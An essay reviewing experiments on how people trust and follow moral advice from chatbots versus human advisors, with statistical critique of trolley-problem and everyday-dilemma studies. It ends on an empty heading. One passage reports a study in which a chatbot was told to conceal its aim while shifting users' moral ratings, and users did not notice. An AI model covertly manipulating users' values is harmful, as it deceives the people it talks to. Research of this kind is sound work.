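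Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions in areas including transport, parole and healthcare. Myers and Everett (2025) suggest in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that this aversion comes from the belief that machines have no inner experience. This complicates the idea that neutrality attracts people to AI, because by "neutral" they may partly mean that it lacks feeling.

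Someone might reasonably object to a machine that makes decisions and see no harm in one that gives advice. A prisoner cannot ignore a machine that refuses parole, whereas the man with the ticket can close the chat window and go to the match.

People also expect machines to judge differently from humans. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, told participants about a bus company on trial after one of its buses allegedly killed a woman's dog. In one experiment, the evidence was either that the company ran 85% of the buses in the area or that a witness who was right 85% of the time had identified its bus. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the likelihood of conviction at 5.30 for a computer judge and 4.61 for a human one. In a later experiment about a taxi, participants expected a human judge to give more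 weight to a witness than to a statistic, and a computer to weigh the two equally. They also expected the computer to be quicker than a human to punish and to reward, with a larger gap for punishment.

A courtroom run by a calculator would probably act on a figure of 85% in the same way whatever the figure was about, and few people would want to be tried that way.

### Expecting a utilitarian

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies, with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, on artificial moral advisors, which are AI systems that help people make ethical decisions. Preregistration means that researchers record their plans before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The advisors were fictional, and participants didn't see any real chatbot's output.

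In the first study, 1,008 participants each read a sacrificial dilemma and gave an opinion, then saw the recommendation of either a human expert or an AI. In some dilemmas the killing was the means of saving the others, as when people hiding from soldiers must smother a crying baby. In others it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room of six patients into a room with one soldier. The human and the AI used the same words, appealing to "the greater good" when they favoured the sacrifice and saying that "killing people is just wrong" when they opposed it.

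Participants trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. The gap in trust was modest, and people still tended to rate the AI above the midpoint of the scale. In the cases where the killing was the means of saving others, participants had less trust in advisors who recommended it than in those who opposed it, whether the advisor was human or AI. This remained true after Myers and Everett accounted for people's tendency to trust advisors who agree with them.

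A second study, with 1,030 participants, added dilemmas closer to ordinary life. In one, an engineer must choose between spending a week building houses for a charity and spending it with her mother, who is stuck at home after an operation. Two-thirds of participants leaned towards the family or local obligation in dilemmas like this, and they trusted an advisor who did the same. But after accounting for whether participants agreed with the advisor, the researchers found no further distrust of the utilitarian one. In a case like the Saturday promise, the man's trust in a chatbot may therefore depend more on whether he agrees with its conclusion than on whether it reasons like a utilitarian.

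This study also asked how surprising the advice was. People were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice, and more surprised when a human gave utilitarian advice. The last study tested the expectation in another way. A gunman tells an office worker to kill a random colleague or else a bomb will kill the five others. Participants saw four advisors respond to three versions of the story:

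| Advisor | Kill one to save five? | Same, but a woman must decide | Kill one to save 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

Participants then guessed which advisor was most likely to be an AI. Of the 377, 48.5% chose the one that was always utilitarian, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They most trusted the advisor that never endorsed the killing, and least trusted the one swayed by the irrelevant detail. In an earlier version of the study without a consistently utilitarian advisor, people thought the erratic advisor was most likely to be an AI. Perhaps people imagine AI as a machine that adds up lives, and if no advisor fits that description, they choose one that seems to malfunction.

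Myers and Everett suggest that people may be averse to machines making moral decisions partly because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian. If that is right, seeing an algorithm as a calculator lowers people's moral trust in it, because they suspect it would push a stranger off a bridge to save more lives. The same view makes the algorithm seem good at tasks such as guessing weights.

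This explanation has two problems. First, people trusted the AI less even when it refused to endorse the killing, so its recommendation cannot account for all of the gap. They may have regarded the refusal as a fluke, since participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less inclined to expect that they would agree again than those who agreed with a human's. Second, in the second study, endorsing killing reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI advisors. People already expect a machine to recommend smothering a baby, whereas the same advice from a person tells them something alarming about him.

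### Feeling too unusual for a machine

A calculator also applies the same operation to everyone, and people may fear that it will overlook what is special about them. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon studied this fear about AI systems that would rate people's character from their behaviour. Of 446 people in the United Kingdom, about 40% thought it unacceptable for AI to measure moral traits such as bravery or sexism, and 26% thought it acceptable. People who expected good scores were more likely to accept them.

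The researchers then had about 500 Americans fill in questionnaires on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Each person scored high or low on each, which gives 16 possible moral profiles. Participants saw an unlabeled bar chart of how common each profile was among 131,015 earlier respondents and guessed which bar was theirs. In this group, 88% thought their profile was rarer than it was. Paying a second group for correct guesses did not remove the error.

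In a final study of 506 people, participants expected AI to make more mistakes about unusual profiles than typical ones. The more strongly they expected this, the worse they thought AI would do at scoring them. Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people may keep resisting such systems even as the systems become more accurate.

Scoring someone's character is more intrusive than answering his question. A chatbot's user can also explain what makes his case unusual. The man can mention that his sister has two strong flatmates, or that she missed his wedding. A reply that uses these details may not feel like the output of a general rule, which could remove this source of distrust.

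### When people judge the advice itself

All the moral studies so far asked people about an imagined machine or one that gave only a sentence or two of advice. Other researchers have shown people full written answers from real models, usually without telling them the source, and these raters have been much more favourable.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of the moral Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a machine's moral judgments from a human's. Raters thought GPT-4's reasoning was better, more intelligent and more trustworthy than that of undergraduate philosophy students, but when asked, they could tell which answers came from the machine. Other studies have compared chatbots with advice columnists. Piers Howe and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with several professional columnists, and Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice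 with that of a representative sample of people and of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column.

Meincke and colleagues, mainly at the Wharton School, also used The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column. They took 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so that the model could not have learned Appiah's answers. They point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in Dillion's study. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to stop raters from choosing on style alone.

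| Study | Model | Human advice | Did raters know the source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | ChatGPT | Professional columnists | No | Raters preferred the AI |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Philosophy undergraduates | No | Raters preferred the AI |
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | General public; The Ethicist | No | Raters preferred the AI to both |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | GPT-4 | The Ethicist | No | AI chosen in 57% of comparisons |
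| Meincke and colleagues, main study | GPT-4 | The Ethicist | No | AI chosen in 53.7% |
| Meincke and colleagues, main study | GPT-4 | The Ethicist | Yes | AI chosen in 46.8% |

The Wharton pilot is unusual in including a panel of 18 ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 17 of whom responded. They chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but with so few experts this is compatible with no preference. Laypeople chose it 59.6% of the time. When raters scored one piece of advice at a time instead of comparing two, the researchers found no significant difference in usefulness.

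The main study, with 642 laypeople, is the best evidence on how the AI label affects people's choice of moral advice. One group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers, knowing which was the AI's, and chose the AI in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the answers without knowing the source and chose the AI in 53.7% of cases.

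Part of the rise from 27.4% may come from a change in the question. The first group said whose advice they would like to receive, while the other two said which advice was more useful. Someone could find a machine's answer more useful and still prefer to hear from a human. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem. Knowing the source lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

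The AI label hurt slightly, when it should have helped if people were drawn to AI's moral advice because they saw it as neutral. However, the comparison was with a well-known expert, whose name carries some weight of its own. The result is evidence against the idea that believing AI is a neutral calculator gives a chatbot special authority on moral questions, at least for the average participant. The belief may still matter for the minority who hold it strongly, or for people who have already chosen to ask a chatbot.

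Other recent experiments have also found that people can doubt an AI without rating its answers lower. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* found this for recommendations on social and personal problems. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, varied what people knew about the source of answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and found that people did not systematically favour the human answers.

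Raters did not prefer the AI on every kind of question. In four of the 20 Wharton dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice were less likely to choose it than people who had not. These were less emotional cases, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. It seems that people sometimes want a verdict and will look for advice elsewhere if the chatbot offers only considerations.

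These studies cannot establish that the advice was right. Raters judged whether it was useful, trustworthy or well reasoned, and fluent writing can raise all of those scores. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training. An answer near a culture's average will seem sensible to most of its members. This would also have been true in 1800, when the average included some views on slavery and women's rights that few people would now defend.

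## Whether people follow moral advice from a known chatbot

People can find a chatbot's moral advice sensible and still ignore it. To test whether the advice changes their judgments, researchers randomly assign people to read advice for or against an act. The swing is the percentage who approve of the act after reading advice for it minus the percentage who approve after reading advice against it. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second approve, the swing is 10 points. To test whether the swing is smaller when people know the advice came from a chatbot, researchers can tell some people that it did and others that it came from a person.

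### Advice about the stranger on the bridge

An early experiment of this kind took place on 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, began by asking the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. At first it argued for the sacrifice. When they rephrased the question and kept asking, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, with no apparent pattern. The researchers kept six of the answers, three on each side.

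They then recruited 1,851 people in the United States and paid each $1.25 for about five minutes' work. Each person read either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem and one of the six answers, three of which argued for the sacrifice and three against. Some saw the answer in a screenshot of a conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers described as an AI chatbot that uses deep learning to imitate human conversation. Others saw the same words attributed to a "moral advisor", with every mention of ChatGPT removed. This made 24 conditions in all. Participants then said whether the sacrifice was the right thing to do.

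Later questions asked who had given the advice and which side it took. Only 767 people got both right, and the analysis covers only them. Their answers on the bridge case were:

| Source of the advice | Approved of the push after advice for it | Approved after advice against it | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

Most people in other studies reject the push, but here a few sentences of advice from either source produced a majority in favour. Advice from either source also changed judgments on the switch case.

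### A gap of 17 points

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect of the advice as "almost the same" whether or not people knew that it came from ChatGPT. This is fair for the switch case, where the test for a difference between the two sources gave a p-value of 0.622. (A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no difference.) But in the bridge case the moral advisor's swing was 17 points larger, with a p-value of 0.054, so the description is a poor one there.

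The 17-point gap narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05, but that does not show that the two effects are equal. The test statistic for the gap was 1.93, which implies a standard error of roughly 9 points (17 divided by 1.93) and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 34 points. To call the two effects almost the same, one would want an interval that excluded any gap large enough to matter, and this one includes a gap of 30 points.

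The bridge result leans towards the moral advisor having more influence than ChatGPT, but the switch result shows no sign of this. The best single estimate from the bridge case is that ChatGPT's advice had about 70% as much influence as the moral advisor's. That is still a lot for a program that had been public for three weeks and gave inconsistent advice. The data firmly support the more modest conclusion that knowing the advice came from a chatbot did not stop people from following it.

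### People's view of their own judgment

Participants also said whether they would have made the same judgment without any advice, and 80% said that they would. Taken alone, that figure could be accurate. Suppose that 40% of people would have approved of the push unadvised. ChatGPT's advice for the push then changed the answers of at least 23% of one group (63 minus 40), and its advice against changed the answers of at least 15% of the other (40 minus 25). These two numbers add up to 38 for any starting figure between 25% and 63%, so the average across the two groups is at least 19%. That is almost exactly the share of participants who admitted that they would have judged differently. (For the moral advisor, the same sum gives at least 27.5%.)

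Many participants had apparently adopted the advisor's view and taken it for their own. Krügel and colleagues worked out what each participant claimed they would have said without advice. The advice was assigned at random, so about the same share of each group should have approved of the sacrifice without it. If participants had understood how the advice affected them, the shares who claimed they would have approved would also have been about equal. Instead, those who had read advice for the sacrifice were more likely to say that they would have approved of it anyway. This happened in both dilemmas and with both sources of advice, with a p-value below 0.01 in all four comparisons.

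Fewer participants (67%) thought the others would have made the same judgments without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

Some people may have known the advice had swayed them but been too embarrassed to say so, having committed themselves to an answer a minute earlier. Whether users are embarrassed or unaware, asking them if a chatbot has influenced their moral views is a bad way to find out.

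### Weaknesses of the experiment

The largest problem is that Krügel and colleagues excluded 59% of the people they recruited. People who barely read the advice were likely to fail the questions about it and unlikely to be persuaded by it. If the excluded people had ignored the advice completely, and exclusions were equally common in every condition, the bridge swing among everyone recruited would have been about 16 points for ChatGPT and 23 for the moral advisor. The true figures are probably higher, since some excluded people may have absorbed the argument and forgotten only who made it.

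The exclusions could also distort the comparison between the two sources, because participants answered the questions after they had seen the advice. For example, people who dislike chatbots might skim advice labeled as ChatGPT's and then fail to recall which side it took. They would be excluded from the ChatGPT group, but similar people would remain in the moral advisor group. The ChatGPT group would then be unusually open to AI, and the label would appear to reduce the advice's influence less than it really does.

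Another weakness is that nobody in the experiment judged the cases without advice. The swing shows that the two kinds of advice had different effects, but not how much each contributed. Perhaps 25% of these participants would have approved of the push without advice, in which case the whole swing came from ChatGPT's advice in favour.

The chatbot is long out of date. Few participants can have used ChatGPT much by December 2022, but chatbot use is now common. Familiarity could have made people more trusting or taught them that chatbots make mistakes. Participants also read a screenshot of someone else's conversation, so they could not object to the advice or ask about a detail. Krügel's team compared the two sources again in *Justification optional*, with 1,269 people. Other researchers have since tested newer models, more ordinary dilemmas and real conversations.

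### Laptops, concerts and uncles

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used six dilemmas that someone might bring to a chatbot, unlike the footbridge trolley problem, which very few people will ever face. In one, a person has promised to attend a birthday party but could go to a favourite band's concert instead, which is close to the situation of the man with the football ticket. In another, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

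In the first of their three studies, 189 people in the United Kingdom read four sentences of advice on each dilemma. Some always received altruistic advice, and others always received egoistic advice. For the laptop dilemma, the altruistic advice said that keeping the promise would build trust and bring more joy than the money. The egoistic advice cited a "fair market opportunity" and said the uncle would understand. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the advice. The researchers told some participants this and told others that the author was Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy".

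Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the egoistic option to the altruistic one. Those who received egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic end. The size of this effect did not detectably differ between the two advisors (estimated gap of about 2 points, p = 0.70).

This is better evidence of equal influence than the bridge result, because the estimated gap is close to zero. However, the standard error was about 5.5 points, so the true gap could still be about ten points, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The researchers also didn't preregister this study and again had no group without advice.

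The participants did not regard the two advisors as equals. They rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, by 57.6 to 51.1 out of 100, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. Yet they rated the advice itself as equally good, whoever they thought had written it. So people who told the researchers that they trusted the machine less did not visibly discount what it had told them. (The team's two later studies, in which people used a live chatbot, concern why they follow the advice.)

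This may explain how artificial moral advisors can influence people a good deal despite the stated distrust that Myers and Everett measured. People think about the advisor when asked whether they trust it, but when asked about the laptop, they think about the uncle, with the advisor's arguments already in mind.

### Four studies from Regensburg

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, reports four experiments on sacrificial and everyday dilemmas. The first used nine sacrificial dilemmas of varying difficulty and compared people who received advice with a control group. The second used twenty everyday dilemmas involving people who were either close to the decision-maker or more distant. Both altruistic and egoistic advice changed decisions in the everyday dilemmas, and the size of the effect depended on social closeness. In both experiments, advice from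 an AI had about as much effect as advice from a human.

In the third experiment, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, people mostly followed their advice. When the two disagreed, people decided based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and neither advisor had an overall advantage.

But people who saw themselves as similar to the human advisor were more likely to follow the human, and people who were more accepting of AI and found its advice useful were more likely to follow the AI. In any of these experiments, if some people discount a machine's advice and others give it extra weight, the two tendencies can cancel out, and a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that the source doesn't matter to anyone.

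The fourth experiment most resembled someone consulting a chatbot after tentatively deciding what to do. Participants decided first, then received advice, then decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their first decision when the advice opposed it, and Wolff again found similar effects for AI and human advisors. Whether people changed their minds depended on how helpful they found the advice.

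Wolff concludes that people use advice of either kind as a shortcut to save effort. The results are compatible with this, but people who find an argument helpful and change their minds may be doing so because the argument is good. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that vary the reasons while keeping the recommendation the same.

### Advice that forbids and advice that permits

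In Wolff's sacrificial dilemmas, advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to do so, while utilitarian advice had little effect. In the fourth experiment, too, people who first made a utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma were especially likely to abandon it when advised against it.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a much larger study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The combination of lower trust and real influence is therefore not limited to Landes and colleagues' British participants.

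The bridge experiment doesn't fit this pattern well. When the advice favoured pushing the stranger, 63% to 72% of participants approved of the push, so utilitarian advice seems to have swayed many of them. One possible reason is that so few people accept the push without advice, which leaves more people to persuade than in a dilemma where half already favour the sacrifice. Another is that the exclusions left mainly careful readers, who may have been more open to an argument about the number of lives saved. Neither explanation has strong evidence.

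If the pattern is real, a chatbot can more easily talk people out of doing harm than into it, at least with a single short message. The evidence from everyday cases is less reassuring, since egoistic advice worked in Wolff's second experiment.

### When the label makes a difference

Outside morality, AI labels have had effects in both directions. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues at the London School of Economics had people read arguments about health, finance and politics. Participants found an argument less persuasive when it was labelled as made by an AI, and they still found an AI labelled as an expert less persuasive than a human expert.

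*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes the opposite result. Participants chatted about a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each participant's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

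This seems to be because they saw no point in arguing. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that it cannot truly hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. People who disagree with a friend usually try to persuade the friend, and so rehearse the case for their own side, but they are less likely to do this with a machine.

These two results need not conflict, because Teigen and colleagues asked people how persuasive finished arguments were, whereas Tomaino had people take part in a conversation. In the moral experiments, nobody could argue with the screenshot of ChatGPT or the four sentences about the laptop, so people's reluctance to argue with a chatbot could not make its advice more persuasive. If that reluctance extends to moral questions, experiments with fixed text will understate how persuasive a known chatbot is in conversation.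 But it may not, because broken promises are very different from exercise times, and people may care enough about a moral view to defend it even against a machine.

### Two weeks later

Two experiments from 2026 followed people for two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot about moral questions, long enough to check whether any changes of mind lasted.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the study whose chatbot had instructions to sound neutral and conceal its aim, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager's promotion of a relative who had performed badly. They then spoke to a chatbot about eight of these scenarios and read its replies on a screen. In four conversations the chatbot tried to change their rating. If the person had given a rating above five, it argued for leniency, and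 if the rating was below five, it argued for strictness. In the other four, a different chatbot kept to subjects that had nothing to do with morality. Two weeks later, 47 people came back. Their average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
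| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The effect seems to have lasted over the two weeks, but the results don't support the paper's claim that it strengthened. Although the averages moved a little further in the chatbot's direction, the differences between the second and third ratings were nowhere near statistically significant.

Part of the change may simply be regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, because some were partly accidents of mood or attention. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, since ratings of their scenarios started near the middle and had little room to drift towards it. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but with only 26 people in the strict group, the size of the change is uncertain.

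Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them. They rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice its influence. That fits what Krügel and colleagues found, although convincingness ratings are an indirect measure of suspicion. The influence was also fairly narrow. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed slightly after the conversations, and the overall effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

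Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of drift by comparing two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one with deontological principles and the other with utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The two groups began with similar judgments, so ordinary drift should have affected both equally.

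The researchers also separated two things that trolley cases confuse. A person who approves of killing one to save five might be a utilitarian, or he might just not mind killing. The test therefore mixes dilemmas in which a harmful act does more good than bad with dilemmas in which it does more bad than good. Let *a* be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when they do more bad than good, and *b* the share he rejects when they do more good than bad. His utilitarian score *U* and deontological score *D* are

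*U* = *a* − *b* and *D* = *b* / (1 − *U*).

Someone who rejects 90% of the first kind and 45% of the second has a utilitarian score of 0.45 and a deontological score of about 0.82. Someone who accepts half of each has a utilitarian score of zero, since the consequences don't affect their answers.

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in deontological score and 1.0 in utilitarian score, which are large gaps. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to about 0.5 and 0.7. Most of the effect remained, but when Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay", they seem to understate the decline in the deontological gap, which shrank by about two-fifths.

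The utilitarian chatbot in the Lyu study was as effective as the deontological one, unlike the utilitarian advice in Wolff's first experiment. Participants had an average of about two and a half exchanges with the chatbot on each of 20 dilemmas, and it always argued from the same moral standpoint. Perhaps a patient defence of the general principle puts people off less than a brief recommendation to sacrifice someone.

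In ordinary life, people also hear other people's opinions. The man with the ticket may accept the chatbot's verdict, then change his mind after talking to his sister.

### From opinions to money

The experiments so far asked people to judge invented cases. People may be easier to sway when their answer doesn't affect them, as when they say that someone else should keep a promise. A few researchers have studied what people do when their own money is at stake.

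In an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024), advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest, and AI advice had as much influence as human advice. But Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that people in economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, cite both studies and point out that this research mostly used advice people could read but not discuss.

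In their own experiment, participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before the final decision, some discussed it live with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers promised that there was no deception. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT correctly believed that it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed that they were talking to a human, despite the promise. In total, 572 people took part, about a quarter of them as advisors.

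Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. This reverses the usual finding about trust in moral advisors, probably because the human advisors were other paid participants instead of philosophers. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisors.

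None of this showed up in the donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues calculated that the results were about five times as likely if chatbot and human advice had the same effect as if their effects differed. The ratio was only 2.4 for the chatbot compared with no advice, so it remains possible that talking to ChatGPT made people give slightly less.

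Nobody had told these advisors to push people in either direction, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the bridge experiment. The chatbot mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. Both almost never challenged a plan outright. When the chatbot suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. When the researchers put the donation decision to the same model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but it did not press the people it advised to do the same.

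In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems instructed to raise money with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was nearly three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children. In the team's other experiments, on persuasion in general, AI also beat champion debaters. Its advantage seemed to come from how much information it could deliver and how quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

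A chatbot can change what people do with their own money if someone instructs it to. Without that instruction, it may barely change their views but leave them more confident that they were right. Much therefore depends on how the man with the ticket asks his question. If he tells the chatbot that he would rather go to the match, it may well help him feel better about going.

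## Whether users defer or are convinced by reasons

Suppose the man with the ticket reads his chatbot's reply and decides to help his sister. He may have thought about how hard it would be for her to find someone else by Saturday and seen that the chatbot was right, which is persuasion by reasons. Or he may have skimmed the reply, noticed that it favoured keeping the promise and followed it, which is moral deference. He helps her in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from a shift in the decisions of a thousand people like him whether they were persuaded or deferred.

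Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. Someone who learns from a physicist that there are more than four phases of matter believes it because the physicist seems to know, not because he has checked. But if a friend talks him out of buying a flashy mountain bike by reminding him that his ride to work is five flat miles, he can see for himself that it is the wrong bike, whether or not the friend knows anything about bikes. People can also do some of both, for instance by finding an argument fairly good and accepting its conclusion partly because they trust the person who made it.

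Asking people whether they deferred or were convinced by the reasons is unlikely to work, since most participants in the first bridge experiment thought they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Researchers can instead change one feature of the advice and see whether its effect shrinks. If people weigh the reasons, they should find the advice much less persuasive without them. The same words should also be less persuasive from an advisor who has shown poor judgment if people are relying on trust in the advisor.

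### The bridge case without an argument

In *Justification optional*, Krügel's team tested the effect of removing the reasons from ChatGPT's advice. They ran the experiment in May 2023. An earlier version of the paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the detailed figures. The team took two of ChatGPT's old answers on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, each with one sentence that made a clear recommendation and several that argued for it. Some participants read the whole answer before judging the bridge case, while others read only the recommendation. As before, the advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could later identify both the advisor and the side it took.

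| Source | Argument included? | Approved of the push after advice for it | Approved after advice against it | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The argument didn't make either advisor more persuasive. ChatGPT even did somewhat better without one, though that could be chance.

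These groups were large enough to rule out a big benefit from the argument. Averaged over the two sources, the swing was 6.5 points smaller with an argument than without. Assuming groups of about equal size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the argument's effect runs from −16 to +3 points, and even a 3-point increase would be small relative to a swing of more than 50.

A better argument might have had more effect. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, the published account of the first bridge experiment, describes ChatGPT's arguments as "not particularly deep". Most of those arguments amounted to the point that five lives are more than one or that killing is wrong, which participants presumably knew.

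The source of the advice may have mattered a little. When the advice included an argument, the swing was 14 points larger for the moral advisor than for ChatGPT, close to the 17-point gap in the first experiment. The team compared all four versions at once and found no significant difference. But two gaps of this size in the same direction suggest that the ChatGPT label reduces the advice's influence somewhat in the bridge case.

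### Relief first, justification afterwards

Krügel and colleagues think that people follow the advice because it spares them a hard choice. Choosing between the two bad options in a dilemma is distressing, so people welcome any recommendation, with or without reasons. Afterwards they justify following it by telling themselves that the advisor was an authority or that the advice made sense. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that much moral reasoning works like this, with the judgment coming first and the reasons later.

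Their evidence is a set of ratings, on scales from 0 to 6, that participants gave after judging the case. Among people who had followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the advice as more plausible than the others did (4.31 versus 3.79) but its source as less authoritative (2.79 versus 3.19). The pattern was the same for advice without an argument. The wording was identical, so ChatGPT's advice can't really have been more plausible. The researchers infer that people who had followed a chatbot couldn't credit it with moral authority, so they compensated by deciding that its advice had been sensible.

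However, this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, and different kinds of people may have followed each source. Suppose that half of each group finds the advice plausible and rates it 5, while the other half rates it 3. If the title "moral advisor" leads equal numbers from both halves to follow the advice, the advisor's followers will give an average rating of 4. If only people who find the advice plausible follow ChatGPT, which has no such title, its followers will give an average of 5. The ratings would then differ even if nobody had adjusted theirs to feel better about a decision.

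Krügel and colleagues consider whether people might have followed the advice because they first found it plausible. They reply that this would require random assignment to have failed. But random assignment makes the groups alike only before they read the advice. The people who then follow ChatGPT may still differ from those who follow the moral advisor.

Their other figures suggest that this is a real problem. Including everyone's ratings reduces the gap in plausibility for argued advice from 0.52 to 0.19, so people who rejected ChatGPT's advice must have rated it at roughly 3.0, compared with 3.6 for people who rejected the moral advisor's. People who followed ChatGPT therefore found its advice much more plausible than people who didn't, whereas for the moral advisor the two ratings were nearly the same. The ratings fit two explanations. People may have judged ChatGPT's advice by its content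 and the moral advisor's by the advisor's title, or both those who followed ChatGPT and those who rejected it may have justified their decisions afterwards.

Another comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on who followed the advice. Participants overall rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 versus 3.29), but the argument didn't make the advice more persuasive. The same was true of the moral advisor's advice. So the change in people's judgments wasn't due to whatever raised the plausibility ratings. The team didn't measure whether participants found the choice distressing or felt better once they had advice, so this still isn't evidence of relief. The published version says only that advice "might" offer it.

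A Japanese experiment comes closer to testing it. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, gave each of 1,814 people advice on one of four decisions, including the switch and bridge cases. People who scored high on a questionnaire about fear of deciding wrongly were more likely to report that the advice had changed their answer, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. One would expect this if advice appeals to people who find decisions difficult. But the effect was small, and Ikeda measured it by asking people what they would have chosen without advice, which people seem to be bad at judging.

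Advice also influenced Japanese participants in the switch dilemma, but it had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma. A separate group that received no advice split almost evenly on the switch, while only 22.5% of them approved of the push on the bridge. This fits the theory quite well, because relief should matter most when people are torn. But it makes the large swings among Americans in the bridge dilemma harder to explain, unless Americans were more torn about it.

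### When the advisor has proved to be a fool

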